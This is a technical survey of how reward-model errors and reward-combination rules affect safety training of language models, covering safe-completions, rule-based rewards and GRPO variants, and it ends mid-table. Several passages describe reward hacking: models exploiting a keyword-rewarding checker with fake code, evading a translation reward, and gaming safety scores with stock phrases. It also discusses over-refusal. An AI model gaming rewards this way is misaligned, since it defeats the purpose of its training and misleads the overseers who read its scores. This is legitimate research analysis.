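On PKU-SafeRLHF, each method could request 1,800 labels from a model. With Llama-3.2-3B, choosing labels separately for each goal gave an average reward of 8.7 across the two goals, compared with 8.3 for random selection, and a reward of 7.7 on the weaker goal, compared with 3.8. Two other selection methods had a lower average than random selection on all three models tested. Choosing labels separately therefore seems to help balance the goals, although the reported variation covers only repeated evaluations, not repeated training.

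### Errors that do little damage, or even help

Not every wrong score needs correcting. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors by their effect on how quickly training raises the true reward:

- **Harmful errors** give a bad response too high a score. If it scores above the best response, the policy can learn to produce it. Even a middling score can slow training if the bad response is more common than the best one.
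- **Benign errors** have little effect. An incorrect score below the policy's current average usually doesn't make a response more likely, and an error on a very improbable response has little influence on training.
- **Beneficial errors** give a mediocre response too low a score. This can speed up training if the policy produces that response more often than the best one.

Reward errors can be beneficial because of how reinforcement learning distributes probability. In the paper's simplest setting, the pressure to produce a response more often equals its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. The paper's worked example gives the best response a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1.

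Suppose the policy starts with a 1% chance of giving the best response and a 10% chance of giving the mediocre one. Its average reward is −0.80. The pressure toward the best response is 0.01 × 1.80 = 0.018, and the pressure toward the mediocre one is 0.10 × 1.60 = 0.16, almost nine times as much. The policy soon gives the mediocre response nearly all the time. It then improves very slowly, because the best response has become rare and its reward is only 0.2 higher.

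If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response scores above average, so the policy moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this saves can be arbitrarily large when the best response is rare enough at the start.

In safety training, the mediocre response might be a stock refusal, and the best one a refusal that explains the problem and offers safe help. Underrating the stock refusal could help the policy learn the best response faster, but the reward model would then score it no higher than harmful instructions. If training stopped before the policy found the best response, the policy might still give harmful instructions, whereas accurate scores would at least have taught it to refuse.

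Shang and colleagues prove that a reward error on an improbable response stays negligible for a given training time if the response is rare enough at the start. The required rarity becomes exponentially stricter as that time grows. This is consistent with the theory Lukas Fluri describes, in which an error on a very rare response can ruin the final policy, because Fluri's result concerns a policy that has fully maximised the learned reward.

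#### A revised accuracy measure

Ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues' *harm-aware accuracy* ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse responses score below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to favour them. For each prompt, with preferred response $y^+$ and worse responses $y_k^-$, the measure gives credit if

$$\max_k r(x,y_k^-)<\max\{r(x,y^+),\,\bar V(x)\}$$

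Here $\bar V(x)$ is the policy's estimated average reward on that prompt. Suppose the average is 2 and the preferred response scores 0.5. If the worse response scores 1, this counts as an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. If the worse response scores 3, it counts as an error under both.

The team trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, and used another reward model to simulate the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward models would lead to the largest improvement, but its correlation with the improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

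The measure is also a poor check for over-refusal. If a useful answer and a refusal both score below average, the measure doesn't penalize ranking the refusal higher, even though the low score discourages the policy from giving the useful answer. Developers would still need to test the trained policy for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Random and systematic errors

The clearest comparison of random and systematic errors comes from training with automatic checkers, such as programs that mark answers to mathematics problems. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its frequency. If a checker randomly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, it multiplies the training signal by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, so 60% of the signal remains when both error rates are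 20%.

For a single goal, a weaker signal mostly slows learning, but too much noise can do more damage. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without flips, but a Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable losses at 20–30% noise, though its wrong labels came from a model's own mistakes and so were not purely random.

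Systematic errors can do much more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to reasoning that was mostly sound, and accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under a correct checker. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code with made-up results, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome, because training made the rewarded mistake more common.

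Learned reward models have similar weaknesses. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that adding a sentence to the worse response calling it safe, and adding a warning to the better one, can reverse their ranking. If a policy learned to add such sentences, the cost model's estimate of harm could stay within the limit while true harm exceeded it, as in the earlier Safe RLHF example.

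Systematic errors in the other direction did little lasting damage in the arithmetic experiments. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to use another format. Safety training may not always offer such an alternative. If a cost model penalises the word "kill", a policy can often choose another word, but refusing questions about the Linux command of that name may be easier than answering them without the word.

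Random noise affects the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness most when one goal's labels are noisier than the other's, because training then favours the goal with cleaner labels. Equal noise weakens both scores relative to the KL penalty, so the policy stays closer to its starting point. Developers can estimate the difference in noise by having careful raters relabel a sample for each goal, and can then correct part of it.

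Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because the policy can learn to exploit them. Errors of equal size in the helpfulness and harm scores don't always cancel. If the reward is the helpfulness score minus the harm score, a stock phrase that adds one point to both leaves the reward unchanged. But if the phrase adds a point to the helpfulness score and takes one off the harm score, the policy gains two points for using it, whether or not the response has improved.

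## OpenAI's safe-completions: multiplying the two scores

OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5 multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores instead of adding or subtracting them, so a response has to do reasonably well on both to earn much reward. Yuan and colleagues described the method, *safe-completions*, in August 2025. It also bases the safety score on the response rather than the request, and counts useful alternatives toward the helpfulness score when the model can't safely do what the user asked.

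### Why refusals depended on wording

OpenAI trained earlier models such as o3 to either comply fully or refuse, based on the prompt. In the paper's main example, a user asked for the electrical details of firing a pyrotechnic igniter from a distance. o3 treated this as a technical calculation and answered with figures. When the user first asked how to light the material at a distance and then requested the same details, o3 treated the prompt as a request for weapons instructions and refused in one line.

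One pair of prompts picked by the researchers can't show how often this happens, but their explanation is plausible. Rewarding a model for refusing the right prompts teaches it to sort prompts but not to recognize which details of an answer are dangerous, so nothing in that training leads it to omit those details once it judges a prompt harmless. The problem is worst for *dual-use* requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. In virology, developers would have to either refuse many students and researchers or let some dangerous details through.

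Under OpenAI's newer rules on questions about crime, the test is whether a response would make a harmful act materially easier, for instance through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. Stated intent still counts. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information it could give to others. But users should no longer be able to get the full answer just by leaving out an incriminating phrase.

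### Three kinds of response

The first stage of training uses example responses, and builds on OpenAI's earlier method for teaching models to reason about a written policy:

1. Researchers add the relevant safety policy to a prompt and tell a model to consult it before answering.
2. The model chooses between a direct answer, a safe-completion and a refusal with redirection, then writes the response.
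3. A second model, which also has the policy, removes unsafe responses.
4. The model in training learns to produce the same reasoning and response from the original prompt, without the policy in front of it.

A direct answer suits a harmless request. A safe-completion gives general guidance without operational detail, like the partial answer to the household chemicals question. A refusal with redirection is for requests that the model can't safely meet even in part. It gives a short reason and constructive alternatives.

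### Helpfulness times safety

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, two reward models score the final response and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 for a response that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline response. The helpfulness score $h$ can be high because the response does what the user asked, or because it supports the user's wider goals and wellbeing with good alternatives and a well-explained refusal.

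Here are invented scores for three responses to a dual-use question.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Partial answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

The partial answer scores highest. If no partial answer were safe, the refusal with alternatives would score highest. A flat refusal, which might have a helpfulness of 0.05, would get almost no reward. This removes the incentive to refuse flatly, which made Anthropic's 2022 assistant overcautious because a flat refusal was often the best response in its harmlessness data.

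However, the product is zero for both a dangerous answer with $s=0$ and a useless reply with $h=0$, so the reward does not favor the harmless reply. The first stage of training reduces this problem because the policy can already write useful refusals before it is trained on this reward.

Multiplying also doesn't stop safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones across many samples, because the policy maximises average reward. Suppose one style of full answer is completely safe 70% of the time and severely unsafe, earning 0, the other 30%. With a helpfulness of 1, its average reward is 0.70, which beats a partial answer that always earns 0.60. Multiplying prevents helpfulness from making up for harm only within a single response.

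### When the safety score is wrong

If the safety model mistakenly scores the full answer 0.9 instead of 0.2, the full answer gets the highest reward, 0.90. Any safety score above 0.6 would have the same result. If the safety model mistakenly scores the partial answer 0.6 instead of 1, that answer's reward falls to 0.36 and the refusal gets the highest reward. The same rule can therefore favor a dangerous answer or an overcautious one, depending on which response the safety model misjudges.

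An error in $s$ changes the reward by that error times $h$. Overrating safety by 0.3 adds 0.30 to the reward for the full answer but only 0.12 to the reward for the refusal with alternatives. Safety errors therefore matter most for the most helpful responses, which on a dangerous request are likely to be the ones with the most usable detail. But if the safety model correctly scores a response 0, the reward stays 0 regardless of any error in the helpfulness score.

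Random errors do some damage too, because they can only raise a score of 0 or lower a score of 1. Suppose the safety model gives only 0 or 1 and is wrong 10% of the time. A dangerous full answer with a helpfulness of 1 then earns 0.10 on average, slightly more than the 0.09 for a bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1. The refusal with alternatives earns 0.36, so giving credit for indirect help also keeps a safe response well ahead of the dangerous one despite the noise.

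### Testing the method

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The *controlled pair* is two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. Both versions had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. The *production pair* is o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, data and general ability.

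Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 anonymised ChatGPT prompts on safety-related topics. Two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit behaviour, and the rest covered hate, sexual content and sensitive information. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent, judged each response safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness on the paper's four-point scale.

Human reviewers also compared responses to 2,000 of the prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. They used their own judgement of what was safe, without seeing OpenAI's policy. A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological weapons, including some that only sounded dangerous. The table compares the safe-completion model with the refusal-trained one in each pair.

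| Measure | Controlled pair | o3 and GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on benign prompts | Similar | Higher |
| Safety on dual-use prompts | Higher | 9 points higher |
| Safety on malicious prompts | Similar | 10 points higher |
| Helpfulness on benign and dual-use prompts | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Helpfulness on malicious prompts | More than 1 point higher | Higher |
| Responses that people rated safe | 90%, against 87% | 90%, against 85% |
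| Comparisons won on helpfulness, according to people | 53%, against 30% | 56%, against 32% |
| Biology prompts: safety | Similar | Higher |
| Biology prompts: helpfulness | About 0.5 points higher | Higher |

#### What changed in the controlled pair

The controlled pair gives good evidence that the whole training method makes answers to dual-use prompts safer without making them less helpful. The pair doesn't show that multiplying the scores was responsible, because the example responses changed along with the reward. Isolating the effect of multiplying would have required a third model, trained on the same examples but with the scores combined another way.

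The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the rating scale. A response that offers useful alternatives scores two points higher than a hard refusal, so a model can raise its score by learning to add them, without helping with the harmful request. The alternatives are a real improvement for some users, but training also rewarded them directly. The human comparisons are a better check. Reviewers chose the safe-completion model as the more helpful one much more often, and they also preferred its balance between helping and avoiding harm.

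On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, however, the safe-completion model in the controlled pair was slightly less safe than the refusal model. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. An answer meant to be useful is more likely than a refusal to include slightly too much information.

Their results on severity fit this explanation. A separate grader, which didn't have OpenAI's policy, rated how much harm each unsafe response could do. In the controlled pair, a larger share of the safe-completion model's unsafe responses posed low or negligible harm. Serious failures also became rarer as a share of all responses, so a rise in minor failures can't fully explain the shift. Human reviewers gave the lowest safety rating a third less often.

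The graded safety score may account for some of this. Because the score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a milder violation earns more reward than a severe one. If every violation scored 0, the reward would give the policy no incentive to make its violations milder.

#### What the production pair adds

GPT-5's gains were larger, but they can't all be attributed to safe-completions. The controlled pair showed no overall safety gain on malicious prompts, so much of GPT-5's 10-point lead over o3 on those prompts probably comes from other differences between the two models. A more capable model may also make better use of the method, as the researchers suggest. The production comparison can't separate these explanations.

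The largest reported difference in severity was on the biology prompts, where 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe responses, so the relative difference across all responses was larger still.

The automated safety grades may share some errors with the training reward, because both apply OpenAI's policies. The human ratings reduce this concern for illicit behaviour but don't cover the other topics. Neither comparison included deliberate errors in the safety score, so they don't test how well multiplying the two scores works when the safety score is wrong.

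### Other ways to combine two scores

#### Llama 2's switch

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open models, describes a reward that switches between the two scores. If the prompt is tagged for safety or the response's safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score. Otherwise, it is the helpfulness score. The team rescales the result before training.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. If the cut-off misses an unsafe response to an untagged prompt, the rule scores that response only on helpfulness. The tags therefore have to catch most risky prompts, which brings back some of the dependence on wording that safe-completions try to avoid.

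On untagged prompts, small errors in the safety score matter a great deal near the cut-off and hardly at all elsewhere. A full answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14 before rescaling, but at 0.16 it gets its helpfulness score, which might be 1. Switching between the two scores also means that a dangerous answer with a safety score of 0.10 would get a higher reward than a bare refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.05. On tagged prompts helpfulness doesn't count, so every error in the safety score goes straight into the reward, and a flat refusal can score as well as a thoughtful one.

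#### Rule-based rewards

Yuan and colleagues present safe-completions as the next step after the rule-based rewards that OpenAI developed for GPT-4. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, add a separate safety term to the usual helpfulness score:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Most of the $\phi_i$ are a language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the response is true, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response judges the user". Written rules define which combinations are good for each type of request, and the team fits the weights $w_i$ so that an ideal response scores at least one point higher than each worse one. The fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. People had to label only 518 responses, which the team used to refine the language model's instructions.

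The team wanted an alternative to human safety comparisons, which are expensive to collect, go out of date when the rules change, and can make a model overcautious if the raters' instructions are vague. When the team trained a baseline policy on human comparisons, the first version refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts in the data included a refusal as one of the bad responses, so most refusals in the reward model's training data were rated as good. After correcting this, the team compared three policies, with researchers judging the responses without knowing which policy produced them.

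| Training | Free of disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 94% | 98% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 85% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97% | 97% |

Rule-based rewards gave the best balance on this test, but it included only 70 requests that the policy should refuse. On a larger set of unsafe prompts from public chat logs, the policy trained on human comparisons was safer, scoring nearly 100% against 96% for the policy trained with rule-based rewards.

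Mu and colleagues also varied the size of the grader, which changed the accuracy of the safety signal. The largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest 44%. With smaller graders, safety stayed about the same but over-refusal increased.

Because the rules add to the reward, an error in one statement's probability changes the total by the same amount however helpful the response is. The rules can also raise or lower the total by only a limited amount. If a policy learns to inflate its helpfulness score by more than that limit, the inflated score can outweigh even a correct verdict that the response is unsafe. Multiplying the two scores would avoid this, because a correct safety score of 0 would still make the reward 0.

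#### Sums of log-sigmoid scores

A sum can behave much like a product if the scores go through the right transformation first. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare each response with a reference response for each goal and use

$$u = \log\sigma(r_h-r_h^{\text{ref}})+\log\sigma(r_s-r_s^{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r_h$ and $r_s$ are the raw helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each $\sigma$ term is the probability that raters would prefer the response to the reference. Adding the logarithms of these two probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If the two judgements are independent, the product is the probability that the response is good by both measures, a logical "and". Subtracting a reference score also gives the raw scores a fixed zero, which they otherwise lack.

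In the paper's example, one response beats both references 90% of the time. Another beats the helpfulness reference 45% of the time and the harmlessness reference 99% of the time. Their raw scores add up to the same total, so training on that total rewards them equally. Multiplying the transformed scores gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45 for the second, so the more balanced response scores about 1.8 times as high.

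The transformation also limits the reward for extreme scores. Raising a harmlessness score from 5 to 10 points above the reference adds 5 points to a raw sum but less than 0.01 to the transformed one. A policy therefore gains little by pushing a score into the range where the reward model has seen few examples. However, the transformation does not limit mistakes about which side of the reference a response belongs on. If an error moves a harmful response from 2 points below the reference to 2 points above it, the transformed reward still rises by 2.

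Wang and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons with a small PaLM 2 model. The transformed sum produced responses that beat the starting model's typical response on both goals more often than the best of nine weighted sums did. Its advantage grew as the policy moved further from the starting model and over-optimisation worsened. In separate training for harmlessness alone, the policy also relied less on telling users to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer, a habit Anthropic's team had noticed. However, the judge in the test of both goals was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the errors in the training reward.

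The team chose references instead of weights. A lower helpfulness reference is easier to beat, so training shifts to harmlessness sooner. For harmlessness only, the team used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. If the reward model overrates flat refusals, a thoughtful response has to beat an unreasonably high harmlessness score.

#### The same errors under each rule

The next table applies the rules to the three invented responses above. In the logarithms, $h$ and $s$ serve as the probabilities of beating the references. The plain sum, $h+s$, is a simplified stand-in for rule-based rewards.

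| Rule | Winner with the original scores | Full answer's safety scored 0.9 | Partial answer's safety scored 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Partial answer | Full answer | Refusal |
| Sum of logarithms | Partial answer | Full answer | Refusal |
| Plain sum | Partial answer | Full answer | Refusal |
| Switch, untagged prompt | Full answer | Full answer | Full answer |
| Switch, tagged prompt | Partial answer and refusal tie | Partial answer and refusal tie | Refusal |

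The product resists these two errors no better than a plain sum does. The tagged switch resists the first error, but only because it ignores helpfulness.

The product of the two scores and the sum of their logarithms always rank responses in the same order, but the sum penalizes a very low score much more. Suppose the safety model wrongly gives 0.001 to a harmless, fully helpful answer about killing a Linux process. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on the sum of logarithms cuts that answer's probability, relative to that of a response with a product of 0.6, by a factor of 600. Training on the product cuts it by a factor of only about 1.8. A smaller coefficient would strengthen both effects. Logarithms therefore give better protection when a very low safety score is correct, but cause worse over-refusal when it is wrong.

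### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI still uses the name "safe completions," and possibly the approach. In December 2025, the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for earlier GPT-5 models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on safe completions, with separate parts for users under 18 and for models acting as agents. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and is better at avoiding needless refusals of harmless ones.

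That is the result the method aims for, but the two models differ in many ways, as o3 and GPT-5 did. We also can't tell from the comparison whether OpenAI still multiplies the two scores. The controlled pair from 2025 is still better evidence about the training method.

Other researchers have kept the older boundary between answering and refusing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change a model's decision to refuse, but steers the refusal towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. This avoids the risk that a partial answer reveals too much, but a user who should have received a partial answer still doesn't get one.

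That risk is hard to score. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model, with some safeguards switched off, that sometimes redirected high-risk biology requests in ways that could still have helped with misuse. OpenAI fixed the problem before release. It is unclear whether safe-completion training contributed, but a safety model that checked only for openly dangerous content could easily give such a response a high score.

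## Adding several rewards: why fixed weights do not fix the balance

OpenAI's safe-completions training multiplies two scores, but developers who train on several rewards usually use a weighted sum. A reward's influence on that sum depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary, and that variation changes from prompt to prompt and during training. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to correct for this in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

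### How GRPO scores a response

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, typically between 4 and 16, and scores each one against the others. A response's *advantage* is

$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_j$ is the response's total reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Older algorithms such as PPO need a second model to estimate how well the policy usually does on a prompt, whereas GRPO uses the group's average. Any constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels out, so the reward model doesn't need a fixed zero point.

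With several rewards, developers usually calculate the advantage from the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how much influence each reward then has. For uncorrelated rewards with weights $w$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

$$\frac{w_i\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}}$$

Suppose helpfulness and safety scores are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 5 and 1. If they are added with equal weights, the total has a correlation of 0.98 with helpfulness and only 0.20 with safety, so safety hardly affects it. Tripling the weight on safety raises its correlation to 0.51, but the correlation for helpfulness is still 0.86. A safety weight of 5 would balance the two, but only until one of the standard deviations changed.

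A wide spread doesn't mean a reward is informative. In one of the team's simulations, three rewards reflected the same underlying value with different amounts of random noise. GRPO mostly followed the noisiest one and learned the other two slowly or not at all.

The team also trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, whose scores varied more. A Llama model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually answered in simple English instead. When the task was translation into Chinese, 69% of its outputs weren't in Chinese, up from 15% before training. Normalising the two rewards separately reduced this to 6%. But adding a penalty for text in the wrong language reduced GRPO's figure to 1%, so a readability score that was easy to exploit caused much of the problem.

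### GDPO: normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same remedy for a different problem. Its example has two responses to a prompt and two goals, each worth one point. If the first response earns nothing and the second meets one goal, the totals are (0, 1) and GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the second response meets both goals, the totals are (0, 2) but the advantages are the same. GRPO still ranks the responses correctly, but it pushes the policy no harder towards a response that meets both goals than towards one that meets only one.

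GDPO, which the NVIDIA team published in January 2026, calculates advantages in three steps:

1. Normalise each reward separately within the group, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply the results by the chosen weights and add them.
3. Normalise these sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the training steps larger.

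The totals (0, 2) now give ±1.41 before the last step, twice the value for (0, 1). MO-GRPO, from September 2025, already used the first two steps with equal weights. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without the third step.

Separate normalisation doesn't help when the goals are exactly opposed. Liu and colleagues say it recovers a signal from three responses that each earn one point, two for the first goal and one for the second. With equal weights it doesn't, because each response's normalised scores for the two goals add up to zero. In a group of two, the scores would cancel in the same way if one response were a full answer that is much more helpful and the other a refusal that is slightly safer.

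Something similar may have happened in an MO-GRPO experiment that combined a general quality reward with a reward for matching a target length. Training barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting goals, but a developer who wants a more helpful assistant might disagree.

#### Results on tool use, mathematics and code

The table shows some of GDPO's results. In the tool-use tests, the model had to call the right software functions in a required format. In the mathematics tests, it had to solve AIME competition problems within 4,000 tokens.

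| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
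| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on every measure here. The tool-use figures are averages over five training runs. On four sets of programming problems, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1 to 3 percentage points when the rewards were correctness and length. Just removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation didn't work, because the 1.5B model never learned the tool-use format.

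Other teams have found a smaller advantage for GDPO. In *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), GDPO beat GRPO on tool use with the 1.5B model but did slightly worse with the 3B one. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on code with four sizes of model. Their averages differed by at most 0.2 points for the three smaller models, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead for the largest.

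#### Weights still don't work as intended

GDPO makes the weights independent of the spread of the scores, but a goal can also dominate because it is easier to learn. In the mathematics experiments, the models learned to write short answers within about 100 training steps, and their accuracy fell during that time. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often the 7B model exceeded the length limit, and only cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

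Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With this rule, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the starting model's, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The weights also had a more predictable effect.

It isn't obvious how to apply this rule to an assistant. In mathematics, accuracy was both the harder goal and the more important one. In Anthropic's 2022 project, harmlessness was the easier goal, so the same rule would reward a harmless response only if it was also helpful. Refusing a dangerous request might then earn no reward for being safe. A developer who puts safety first would have to reward helpfulness only in safe responses, so the easier goal could still dominate.

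### When a trivial difference counts as a violation

Normalising each reward separately also removes information about the size of the differences between responses. For four responses, safety scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98 normalise to 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 normalise to the same values, although the last response is a complete violation.

The next table adds invented helpfulness scores and gives equal weights to both goals. GDPO's advantages are those before the batch step.

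| Response | Helpfulness | GRPO, safety 0.99 or 0.98 | GRPO, safety 1 or 0 | GDPO, either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | −0.93 | 0.16 | −0.43 |
| Second | 0.5 | −0.46 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Fourth, the less safe one | 0.9 | 1.38 | −1.45 | −0.11 |

GRPO strongly encourages the fourth response when its safety score is only 0.01 lower and strongly discourages it when the response is a real violation. GDPO mildly discourages it in both cases. This could make the policy less helpful for no good reason when the safety goal is nearly solved, and it makes the penalty for real violations too weak. GRPO does well here because both scores run from 0 to 1 and a difference of the same size matters about equally on either scale.

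GDPO's batch step doesn't limit the problem. The advantages in each group already average zero, so the step only divides every sum in the batch by the same number. The fourth response keeps its negative advantage, and safety noise stays just as large relative to helpfulness. The step can also make noise larger in absolute terms. For training with a single reward, *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that it multiplies the advantages by $\sqrt{B/M}$, where $B$ is the number of prompts in the batch and $M$ is the number whose responses received different scores. If only a quarter of the prompts had responses with different scores, their advantages would double.

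GRPO has a similar weakness when the total rewards are nearly equal. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise in the rewards, halving the rewards' standard deviation at least quadruples the lower bound on the squared error of the training signal. GDPO has this problem more often because a single reward with a small spread is enough to cause it.

At the other extreme, four identical safety scores give no safety signal. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes how the signal fades as a model's responses to harmful prompts become more alike. Under GDPO, a difference of 0.01 between safety scores is therefore enough to take safety from no influence to full influence.

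One safeguard is to add a small constant to each reward's standard deviation. A constant of 0.05 would reduce the fourth response's normalised safety score from −1.5 to −0.14 in the trivial case, but only to −1.36 for the real violation. GDPO's published formula has such a constant in the batch step but not in the first step. Another option is to measure each reward's mean and standard deviation before training and keep them fixed. Ichihara and colleagues tried this for translation, and it worked almost as well as MO-GRPO. They warn that spreads differ between kinds of text, so measurements from one dataset may not suit another.

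### SAW and CorrGRPO

SAW, from June 2026, is designed to give less weight to goals that the policy has nearly mastered. For each reward, it calculates the *coefficient of variation* (the standard deviation divided by the mean) over the whole batch and sets the weight in proportion to it. It can adjust the rewards in GRPO or the normalised scores in GDPO.

SAW gives the right result both when the safety scores are nearly equal and when there is a real violation. If the four responses in the table were the whole batch, the coefficient for helpfulness would be 36%. With nearly equal safety scores, the coefficient for safety would be 0.5%, safety would get about 1% of the weight, and GDPO would strongly encourage the fourth response. With the real violation, the coefficient for safety would be 67%, safety would get 65% of the weight, and the fourth response's advantage would be −0.97.

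This method works less well if violations are serious but rare. It considers only the spread of scores across a batch, so it gives a goal with a few disastrous failures a low weight, much as it would a goal that the policy has mastered. Suppose one response in a thousand scores 0 for safety and all the others score 1. The coefficient is then about 3%, which gives safety 8% of the weight if helpfulness stays at 36%. If the violation is the fourth response in the table, its advantage is +2.3 before the batch step, so training would encourage it.

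The coefficient also depends on where the scale puts zero. Adding 5 to every helpfulness score doesn't change which response is better, but it reduces the coefficient from 36% to 4%. This limitation, which He and colleagues acknowledge, matters most for learned reward models with no known range.

The measured gains are small. Adding SAW to GDPO raised tool-use accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% on the 1.5B model and from 35.6% to 36.6% on the 3B model. For summaries, the combined score for quality and brevity rose from 18.80 to 19.07 out of 20. But SAW added less than 3% to training time, while an alternative that compares the training gradients of each reward added about 160–190%.

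CorrGRPO, from September 2026, keeps the total reward and the stated weights, and changes what GRPO divides by:

$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\text{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_l\sum_m\rho_{lm}}}$$

The denominator is the square root of the sum of the correlations $\rho_{lm}$ between all pairs of rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. For two rewards it is $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$. It is the same for every response in the group, so CorrGRPO ranks the responses as GRPO does, but it changes how strongly each prompt affects the policy. A reward with a wide spread still dominates the total, so a developer using CorrGRPO has to put the scores on comparable scales first.

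Trivial differences in the total stay small because the denominator doesn't shrink with the spread of the scores. The fourth response in the table would have an advantage of 0.76 in the trivial case and −1.17 if it were a real violation. However, the denominator does shrink when the rewards conflict. In this example, helpfulness and safety have a correlation of −0.93, which makes the advantages 3.7 times as large as they would be with no correlation. Prompts on which the goals conflict, and any errors in their scores, would therefore have more influence on training.

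### Few tests on helpfulness and harmlessness

The papers that introduced these methods mostly tested them on other pairs of goals.

| Method | What it holds constant | What can still upset the balance | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MO-GRPO | Each reward's influence within a prompt, whatever its scale | Trivial differences count in full | Simulated choices, translation, instructions with a target length |
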